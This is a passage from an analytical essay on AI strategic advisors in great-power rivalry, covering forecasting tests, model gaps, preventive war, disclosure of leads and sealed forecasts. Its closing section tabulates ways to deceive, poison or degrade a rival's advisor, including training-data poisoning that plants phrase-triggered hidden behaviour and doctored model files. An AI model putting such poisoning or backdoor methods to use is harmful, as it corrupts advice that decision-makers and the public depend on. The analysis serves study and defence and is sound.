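A government in a hurry could test its advisor on past events, such as Egypt's attack in 1973, but a modern model has read many accounts of that war and can "forecast" the attack from memory. Even a little leakage is enough to make the test misleading. If an advisor's true score is 0.20 but it already knows the answers to a tenth of the questions, its measured score falls to 0.18, the same difference that takes 780 questions to detect when the advisor hasn't seen the answers.

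Testers can choose events from after the model's training ended, but a model that searches the web may still find pages written after those events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). Its developers found that 1.65 per cent of its search results leaked later information, which might have affected the comparison because the lead was only 0.003. They also tested it on 64 questions about the future, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

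We can check an advisor's consistency without waiting for outcomes. Its probabilities for war and for no war should add up to 100 per cent, and the chance of war by December can't be lower than the chance of war by June. An advisor that fails such a test must be wrong somewhere, and Mandel and Barnes cite a study that made forecasts more accurate by removing inconsistencies. But an advisor can pass every test and still be badly wrong. In the first bargaining example, A's advisor put A's chance of winning at 0.85 when it was really 0.6. If it also put B's chance at 0.15, its estimates were consistent but still made a deal impossible.

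A government could also grade a ten-year forecast after one year by comparing it with what good forecasters believe by then. This rewards an advisor for seeing early what others will soon see, but it also punishes one that is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose that in January 2022 one advisor had given Kyiv a 70 per cent chance of holding out against a Russian invasion and another had given it 10 per cent. If experts consulted just before the invasion had also said 10 per cent, the first advisor's squared error against their forecast would have been 0.36 and the second's 0. Measured against what happened, which was that Kyiv held, the errors would have been 0.09 and 0.81. A government that had switched to the second advisor because of the early grades would have made a serious mistake.

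### Simulated crises

Simulations can supply as many crises as a government wants. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test causal forecasts, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. But skill in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

The rankings may not even carry over from one simulated crisis to another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against the other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. With a deadline, Claude won only two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. A government that had tested them only on open-ended crises would have chosen the wrong advisor for a crisis with an ultimatum. The samples are small, and as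 Payne notes, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal.

The models' average accuracy was also a poor guide to how they would do at the decisive moment, because an average over hundreds of routine turns hides an error on a crucial one. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by only 85 points on average, on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. But in one game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

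No model in any of the games chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Real governments make concessions in most disputes. A simulation in which no model concedes may show which one fights best, but it gives little evidence of which could find a deal that both sides prefer to war.

Other experiments measure a model's inclinations, which are easy to confuse with its quality. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion. Each of five scenarios had 128 versions, made by switching seven facts between two values, such as a high or low chance of victory. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, answered every version 100 times. High domestic support raised its rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while heavy military casualties and heavy civilian casualties each lowered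 it by less than 8.

Chupilkin then gave one of the scenarios to four more models. Their average ratings ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a bigger difference than any single fact had made to GPT-4o-mini's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was even slightly less willing to invade when victory was likely. These models are now old, but the method still has no correct rating to compare the answers with, so the experiment can't show whether the cautious model or the aggressive one gave better advice. Even two models from the same company, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, averaged 2.1 and 32.7. A government that switched between two such models could change the advice it received without any evidence that the new advice was better.

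### What rivals can know about the gap

All this applies to a government testing its own advisor. It knows much less about its rival's. Even if it obtained a copy of the rival's model, it would not have the secret data and trained staff that the rival combines with it. If the government ran both models on 100 questions and its own came out 0.02 ahead, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a lead of 0.06 to a deficit of 0.02, given the variation assumed earlier. The government would find it even harder to prove any lead to its rival.

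This makes the disagreements described in the previous section hard to resolve. In one example there, two advisors were each right 70 per cent of the time about which side was stronger, and the two governments could no longer settle if each believed its own advisor was right 78 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing such a belief was wrong, a government would have to check about 225 of its advisor's forecasts. At 20 a year, that would take 11 years, and few governments get to check even one forecast a year about who would win a war.

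Governments may also misjudge how quickly a rival's advisor is improving. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, although some experts doubt that this is a special problem. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that put AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year at only 5 per cent. An accurate estimate of a rival's advisor could therefore be badly out of date within months.

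Very large gaps are easier to see. In the spring of 2025, 93 questions were enough to show that the professionals were well ahead of the AI systems. Two great powers that both use leading models are unlikely to be that far apart in forecasting skill, so each will have to estimate a fairly small difference from poor evidence. Each should therefore discount any apparent lead. If leads between such rivals are typically about 0.02 in either direction, and a test with a margin of error like the one above shows a lead of 0.02, the best estimate of the true lead is only about 0.01. The side that appears to be behind should discount its disadvantage in the same way before deciding that it has to attack while it still can.

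## How large a lead is, how long it lasts and whether force could end it

No government publishes a comparison of its AI advisor with a rival's. The nearest substitute is the gap between the models these advisors run on, which researchers measure in months.

### How far apart the models are

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.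 The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American agency that insisted on running an American model on its own machines, without a closed developer's help, would therefore be about three months behind a Chinese agency that did the same with a Chinese model.

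Some other tests show a longer lag. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October, matched the closed models of six to seven months before. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. War brings problems that nobody has published in advance, so the longer lag may be the better estimate for AI advisors.

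American models also differ from one another. From January 2026 until about May, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the closed ones on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, a lag of about four months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the same index. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November, so one company's update raised the score by as much as that average gap. A government that uses the wrong supplier or updates slowly could lose its country's whole lead.

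A lead of a few months makes little difference to forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute equated 0.017 Brier points with roughly a year of AI progress, so a three-month lead would improve the score by about 0.004 points. Under the assumptions of the previous section, confirming a difference that small would take more than 15,000 questions.

### From better models to better advice

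These figures cover only publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the American government can use those while the Chinese army uses Kimi, the gap is wider than 93 days. But Chinese companies may also have better models than they release. Slow adoption can also cancel a lead. If American models are three months ahead, but the American armed forces take six months to install one and the Chinese army takes two, the Chinese army is a month ahead in the models it uses.

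Secret data could widen the gap or reverse it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about the race for AGI in which participants suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. A model trained on such data might provide information about a rival's forces that no public model could. The country with the second-best model might also have the best spies, and the data they collect could give it the better advisor.

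Computing power determines how many copies of an advisor can work at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If one attempt in a thousand produces a plan that would defeat an enemy's air defences, a side that can make 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of finding such a plan, and a side that can make 700 has about a 50 per cent chance, provided that it can recognise a good plan. Extra copies help much less with forecasting, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. A planning staff would also need only a small part of China's 10 per cent, so the national totals probably exaggerate the American advantage in advice.

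### How a lead shrinks or grows

A follower can question a leading model and train its own model on the answers. This works on any model that the public can use, but not on a classified advisor whose answers the follower never sees. Theft could close the gap between models overnight, since a trained model is a file, though the thief would still need chips to run it. Spies can also help by reporting which methods worked, so that the follower can skip the failed experiments. Delaney thinks American security is unlikely to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American AI projects. A follower can also learn some of this from published research.

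Open-weight models limit how far behind any state has to be. Russia or Iran could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and, by Raschka's measure, be about three months behind the best public models without training anything. They would still need chips to run the model and useful secret data to give it.

A follower can become dangerous without matching the leader. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, despite its lag, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws by studying repairs that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Once both sides' models can do a task like this, having been first gives little advantage in that task.

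A lead could grow if AI does more AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its better models let it work twice as fast as the follower. After six months it has done twelve months' work at the follower's pace, and its lead has grown from three months to nine. Even if both sides doubled their speed and the lag stayed at three months, those three months would contain twice as much progress. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling self-reinforcing leads from temporary ones, though its subject is economic dominance.

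Raschka's figures show no clear sign of a runaway lead. Since 2024, several leading open-weight models have come out two to six months behind: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These are all public models, though, and a company whose AI was greatly speeding up its research might keep its best models private.

### Whether a few months are enough for a war

A rival that is three months behind may still be three months behind a year later, because the leader keeps improving too. If the lag is steady, neither side expects its chances in a war to be worse next year, so neither has the usual reason to start a preventive war.

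A particular discovery can still lose its value. If an American advisor found a flaw in Chinese air defences that no weaker model could have found, a Chinese advisor with the same facts might find it within three months. In the earlier example, a leader with a temporary advantage attacked if its extra chance of winning was large enough. The table shows how large that extra chance had to be for advantages of different lengths.

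| How long the advantage lasts | Extra chance of winning that justifies attack if the rival later bargains hard | The same if the rival later concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Three months | 1.4 points | 11.2 points |
| One month | 0.5 points | 10.4 points |

A shorter advantage is more tempting because the rival has less time to compensate the leader for waiting. But these figures are based on the assumption that the odds on the first day decide the whole war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States and its allies took more than five months to assemble their forces and start bombing, so a three-month advantage would have run out before the fighting began. The 2026 war against Iran was still going on nine months after it started. If a war lasts a year and better advice helps only in the first three months, a 6-point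 advantage might average about 1.5 points over the whole war, which is barely enough to justify an attack even against a rival that would bargain hard.

An attacker can keep its early gains after its lead in AI advice ends. If it destroys the enemy's air force in the first week, for example, a later improvement in the enemy's advisor will not bring the aircraft back. A lead of a few months is therefore more useful for a cyberattack or a surprise raid by forces already in place than for an invasion that takes months to prepare.

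### When leaders use force to stop a shift in power

The most detailed analysis of preventive attack over AI concerns AGI rather than advisors. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which may not escalate into wars.

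In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes a framework with four variables: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The risk of war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will stay ahead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in telling leaders how powerful AI may become, because it could make them more willing to attack. A company that exaggerates what its AI advisor can do might also make its customer's rivals more willing to attack.

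Experts disagree about how large the shift would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. If so, the state that fell behind would have much less to fear. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns in the same collection that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Both may be right, since leaders could fear losing their deterrent even if the technology could not neutralise it.

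In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He considers strategic decision-making too complex for even hugely intelligent AI to bring proportionate gains. That is a reason to expect a lead in AI advisors to matter less than a lead in, say, cyber weapons. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who think this way have little reason to start a war over a three-month lag, but they could change their minds. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted their government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's lead would last.

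Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to learn enough about the other's progress to know when to attack.

The obvious danger of using force is nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, also in the 2025 collection, considers three ways to deter an attack on AI development: protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and offering rewards that make peace more attractive. Retaliation is a weaker threat against cyberattacks or sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Bombing a data center that runs a military AI advisor might therefore also cut off businesses and hospitals that rely on it, which would make the victim more likely to retaliate.

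**Whether conflict is inevitable.** Suppose a state holds half of a disputed prize, war would cost it 0.1 of the prize's value, and its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the state. Waiting is worth 0.3 if the rival later attacks and 0.5 if peace lasts. Attacking now is therefore better only if the state thinks a later war is more than 50 per cent likely. An advisor that wrongly raised that estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would change the decision from waiting to attacking.

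The danger becomes serious only when all four variables favour attack. Leaders must expect to end up at the mercy of a hostile rival and think that force can prevent this without causing a general war. If four such beliefs were independent and each had an even chance of being held, leaders would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time. But the beliefs are probably linked, because leaders who regard a rival as implacable are also likely to fear its technology.

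*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, much as strategists once modelled nuclear rivalry. In any such game, the appeal of a strike depends heavily on how long it would delay the rival. A strike against an AI advisor would probably cause very little delay.

### Whether a strike could remove an advisor

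Training a leading model takes enormous data centers, but running one copy does not. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. It fits on a portable drive and can run on a single rack of suitable chips. A government could keep copies in bunkers, on ships and in embassies. Even if an enemy destroyed them all, the government could download an open-weight model and start again with its own secret data, if it had backed that data up too.

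An attacker could do more damage to what an advisor depends on, such as data centers, satellites, communications and trained staff, than to the model itself. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Such an attack might interrupt an advisor's work at a critical moment, which could matter in a short war, but it would not erase what the owners had already learned from the advisor.

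Bombing the largest data centers could also delay a rival's next model. This would help a better-advised attacker more than a worse-advised one. A worse-advised attacker would still face its rival's existing advisor in the war it had just started. A better-advised attacker could keep improving its own advisor while its rival's stayed the same. If it was three months ahead and stopped the rival's training for a year, it could end up fifteen months ahead. That may be one reason an attack to preserve a monopoly is more likely than an attack to prevent one.

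The rival could limit the damage by copying or downloading other countries' models. If China could no longer train its own models, it could use Amazon Ergo, which is only about three months behind Kimi. An attacker that wanted a lasting lead would also have to stop its own companies from publishing their models.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a strike can destroy a facility without ending the effort behind it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the French-built reactor, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate, and France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq lost its most visible route to plutonium. But the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to do so in secret. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people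 into a hidden program to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011, drawing on Iraqi sources, that the attack gave urgency to a program that had been drifting.

Defenders of the Osirak strike can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But by then Iraq had hidden its program so well that the coalition missed most of its sites. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed did more to end the program than the strike had. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far either.

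A reactor is a much easier target than an advisor, because it is large, stays in one place and takes years to replace. The attack on Osirak is a closer parallel to an attack on the data centers and chip factories that future models depend on. Iraq could not replace the reactor without France, and a country that relied on foreign chips might also struggle to replace what it lost. Like Iraq, it would have a reason to hide whatever it built next.

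States can make such attacks less tempting by protecting their AI infrastructure. Burdette and Demelash recommend data centers that are dispersed, hardened and redundant. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would put such resilience ahead of winning the race. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Much of this protection is cheap for an AI advisor because it mostly means keeping spare copies, though each extra copy gives spies another place to steal it from.

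## Whether to show or hide a lead

A better AI advisor cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But if its owner reveals it, the rival may copy it, prepare for the plans it produces, or attack before the lead grows. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with secrecy using the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but hasn't told anyone about the machine by the time a rogue American general launches one.

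The film's machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy learns of them. A new tank is still useful after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles is useless once the enemy has fixed the flaw it exploits. Much of what an AI advisor finds would be vulnerable to disclosure in the same way.

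### Which secrets a state can afford to show

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes benefit from revealing such capabilities, which most scholars had assumed states keep secret. They say the choice depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the rival could respond.

In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. The release revealed that the United States could intercept these conversations, but it had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. According to East German intelligence, the Americans also had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet command of nuclear forces. They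 kept it secret because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

Whether it is better to show or hide a lead can change over time. In the 1960s the American navy could track Soviet missile submarines, which gave it a unique warning of preparations for a major war. It kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they found out. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, a navy communications specialist, gave the secret away, and the Soviets developed longer-range missiles that let their submarines stay close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of their ability to find the submarines, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress. Long told the journal International Security (2021) that the admirals had become confident the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines, even if they knew why they needed them.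 He thinks the disclosure was fairly effective in discouraging Soviet competition, though the Soviet Union had many other reasons to give up an expensive race.

The table applies the same reasoning to things that A's advisor might discover about B.

| | B could respond quickly | B would need years to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A has no alternative | Hide: the only known flaw in B's radar software | Unclear: the only workable plan, which relies on B's shortage of minesweepers |
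| A has alternatives | Unclear: one of forty flaws in B's radar software | Show: one of several ways to cut off B's fuel imports |

A government with a good advisor can more easily replace a discovery that it reveals. A government that knew of only one flaw in B's radar software would hide it, but a government whose advisor had found forty could show B one as proof of its lead and lose little when B repaired it. The risk is that B would then search the rest of the software and find some of the others.

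The advisor is also harder to counter than any one of its findings. B might repair its radars in days, but it would probably need months to match a leading model and years to build as much computing power. So Green and Long's framework suggests that A should show how good its advisor is in general and hide most of its findings. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives similar advice about weapons, which is to reveal what a force can do but not how.

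Secrecy also causes problems at home. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail in use. Green and Long add that even in classified war games, many players know nothing about the most secret programs and have to trust that they work. If only a dozen officials knew about an AI advisor, few people could notice its mistakes.

### The codebreakers' secret

After British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament in 1927 to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, the Soviets switched to ciphers that the British could not break. The Allies were far more careful to hide their codebreaking in the Second World War. From 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of the messages that German forces had encrypted with Enigma machines. These messages were the Allies' best source on where the U-boats were, and Germany could have quickly changed its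 encryption if it had found out that the Allies were reading them. When its navy added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines in February 1942, the British could not read the U-boats' messages for ten months.

Green and Long's reasoning implies that the Allies should have hidden their codebreaking, and they gave up a good deal to do so. Before attacking a convoy bound for North Africa, the British usually sent an aircraft to fly over it, so that the Germans and Italians would think the aircraft had found it. In June 1941, decrypts revealed the positions of the supply ships that had supported the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty decided to leave two of them alone, because losing them all at once might make the Germans suspicious. Other British ships came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them anyway. In September 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked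 the Republican candidate for president, Thomas Dewey, not to reveal that the United States had been reading Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor, because the Allies were still relying on Japanese messages for news of Hitler's plans. Dewey, who went on to lose the election, kept quiet about what might have been his best argument against President Roosevelt.

Churchill almost certainly did not let the Luftwaffe destroy Coventry in November 1940 to hide the fact that Britain was reading Enigma messages, though a popular story says he did. The decrypts warned of a large raid but did not clearly identify the target. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was safe, and the British public did not learn the full story of the codebreaking until 1974.

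The Allies were already fighting when they made these choices, so they could no longer deter the war. Stealth aircraft are a better example for peacetime. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that it could build aircraft that radar struggled to detect, while apparently feeding them false information about how. In November 1988 it officially acknowledged one such aircraft, the F-117, and unveiled another, the B-2. An article in War on the Rocks counts this among the successful disclosures of the Cold War, and a 1988 CIA assessment found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The United States could reveal what the aircraft did without revealing how they did it, whereas Britain could not have shown Germany a decrypted message without revealing that it had broken the German cipher.

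### Why an advisor is hard to display

Countries can parade missiles or test them in view of a rival's satellites, but even these displays can mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with their missiles and antennas on deck, looked more formidable than American ships, which carried better missiles inside their hulls.

The quality of an AI advisor is much harder to demonstrate, because it becomes clear only from results. A rival will discount an unsupported claim that the advisor is excellent, as it would any other claim of strength. In the winter of 2021–22, the United States published much of what it knew about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, partly to try to deter the attack. Many European officials were sceptical, partly because they remembered that American claims about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. The invasion proved the warnings right, but by then they could no longer deter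 it.

### Sealed forecasts

A government could prove its advisor is accurate without revealing how it works, by sealing the advisor's forecasts and opening them later. Suppose on 1 January A's advisor estimates the probability of each of 200 events in the coming year. A saves the estimates in a file, adds a long random number and applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. A publishes only the string. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the string, and changing a single digit in the file would produce a completely different one.

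On 31 December A publishes the file itself. B applies the same function and gets the same string, so it knows that A has not altered the forecasts since January. B can then calculate their Brier score. If it is 0.12, when answering 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.25, B has good evidence that A's advisor can forecast such events. B has learned nothing about the model or its data, and A's warnings are too old to be of use. (The random number stops B from guessing. Without it, a file that held a single whole-number percentage would have only 101 possible versions, and B could try them all in an instant.)

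But A could cheat by sealing many sets of forecasts and opening only the best. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers. Even if its advisor had no forecasting skill, A could seal every set, have intermediaries post the strings in different places, and at the end of the year open the one that was completely right. With just 20 random sets, A would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least eight answers right in one of them.

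To prevent this, A has to announce in advance where its one official string will appear and when it will open the file, and B has to ignore any other file that A later produces. If A doesn't open the official file, B should give A the worst possible score. Someone other than A should choose the questions, because A could pick easy ones or ones about events it controls, such as its own missile tests. The two governments could agree on a neutral body to set the same questions for both, although that would require more cooperation than many rivals manage.

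Sealing forecasts does not reduce the large number needed to tell two good advisors apart. Opening the file can also expose a source. If A had given a 97 per cent chance to a test that B was planning in secret, B would start looking for a spy. A could leave out such questions, but they are the ones most likely to impress B. A record of good forecasts also does not prove that A's advisor can plan a war. A could seal a war plan too, but opening it would give the plan away.

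### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used sealing of this kind when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three flaws that the model found and developers had already fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only hashes and promised the details after the repairs.

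Anthropic's claims that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws were much easier to believe than claims about an AI strategic advisor would be, because the software's developers can check within hours whether a flaw exists. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls it a step up from earlier models. Even in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few commentators who openly doubted the company's claims.

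Governments took the announcement seriously straight away. That day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that the model dominated that month's International Monetary Fund meetings, where the governor of the Bank of England called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The president of Germany's central bank wanted all relevant institutions to have access, not only big American companies (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

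China had no access to Mythos. In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own version as a deterrent, as Shen reported in *Mutually assured disruption* (2026). Zhou's company sells cybersecurity, so he had a commercial reason to be alarmed. But Chinese officials also feared that the United States would use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and were preparing sanctions in case Washington acted first, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In September the minister of state security named Mythos as a sign of growing danger to China's critical infrastructure, though he did not accuse anyone of having used it against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). His worry was plausible, since the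 National Security Agency was already testing the model in May, as Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

By the end of June a Chinese developer had released a model that rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws (Mallett 2026, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*). This was less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, a short time to build such a model, so work on it had probably begun earlier. If so, hiding Mythos would not have preserved the lead for long.

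The announcement also seems to have helped start talks. Chen reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had shown little interest in discussing AI safety with China, but by May White House officials were calling a channel of communication essential because of systems like Mythos. After a summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel may achieve little, since a former State Department official told Axios that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States.

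Nobody attacked anyone over Mythos, but the case is only a rough guide. Anthropic is a company, and it said its aim was to help defenders, not to deter China. Mythos also threatened software that every country uses, which gave both governments a shared fear. A strategic advisor that helped only one of them would not create that shared fear.

### When showing a lead makes war less likely

Whether a display calms a rival depends a good deal on when the lead takes effect. In the earlier example of preventive war, the whole future of a disputed prize is worth 10 and war costs each side 0.5. Suppose A's advisor has already cut B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4, and will keep it there, but B doesn't know this. B still thinks war is worth 4.5 and won't accept less, while A knows war is worth 5.5 to it. Together they demand the full 10, so no deal would leave both better off than war. If A proves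 what its advisor can do, B realises that war is worth only 3.5, and there is room to settle.

Now suppose that A shows an advisor that its forces cannot use until next year. B's chance of winning is still 0.5 today, so war now is worth 4.5 to B. If A bargains as hard as it can next year, waiting is worth only 4.15, so B attacks. The lead is the same size as before, but B now has a reason to attack before A's forces can use the advisor. A government that wants to deter its rival should therefore show an advisor only after its forces have put it to use.

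Showing a particular discovery during a crisis is also less useful than it looks. Long points out that a rival may back down, repair the weakness the discovery revealed, and return to the dispute two years later. The side that showed its discovery will have given up its advantage for a short delay, unless it can turn the rival's retreat into something lasting, such as a signed border treaty.

Showing its lead can also help A when B overestimates it. In the same example, if B thinks its chance will fall to 0.3 next year, it attacks no matter what A promises. If B knew the true figure was 0.45, it would rather wait, so A has good reason to show how small its lead is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists openness among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack AI development, but he also lists hiding the facilities, and it is hard to do both.

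Proving that an advisor is good is much easier than proving that it is no better than it looks. A can use sealed forecasts to show that its advisor is at least as accurate as its score, but this does not rule out that A has a stronger system in reserve or made the forecasts slightly worse on purpose. B could exclude these possibilities only by inspecting A's computers and secret data, which A is unlikely to allow.

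## How a rival's advisor can be deceived, poisoned or degraded

A state whose AI advisor is worse than its rival's may still be able to cause the rival's advisor to give bad advice. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" among Chinese military writers, who recommend attacking the data, algorithms and computing power behind an enemy's AI all at once. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train its adversaries' military AI.

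An attacker has roughly six places to interfere with an AI strategic advisor.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | What the attack can achieve | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world the advisor observes | Only its own forces, which it can hide, move or imitate | A false picture of its strength or plans | Sensors or spies disagree |
| Public text | A website | False answers, mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage | The advisor cites a known propaganda site |
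| Private training data | An insider, a contractor or a break-in | Hidden behaviour that a certain phrase sets off | Checks on the data, or odd answers in tests |
| The model itself | A break-in, or a doctored model that the victim installs | Almost any change in behaviour | The file differs from a trusted copy |
| Computing supply | A way to overload, jam or cut off the machines | Slow or missing answers | Usually at once |
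| The people who read the advice | A way to reach them, such as a forged recording | Leaders believe bad advice or ignore good advice | They check the advisor's original output |

### Decoys for machines

An attacker can fool an advisor's sensors without access to the advisor itself. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue side fired on what looked like Red's artillery and seemed to destroy it. Red's commander later explained that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them. Blue had lost more than half its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

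A decoy for an AI system has to fool a machine rather than a person. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes how generative AI can produce false radar, heat and sound signatures for other machines to read. Chinese companies already sell inflatable decoy radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage that hides equipment from cameras, radar and heat sensors.

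A strategic AI advisor usually works from reports written by people and other systems rather than directly from sensor data. An attacker can still deceive it by staging something for them to report, such as a troop movement that points to the wrong stretch of border. The advisor's owner is most likely to notice the deception through a source that the attacker did not fool.

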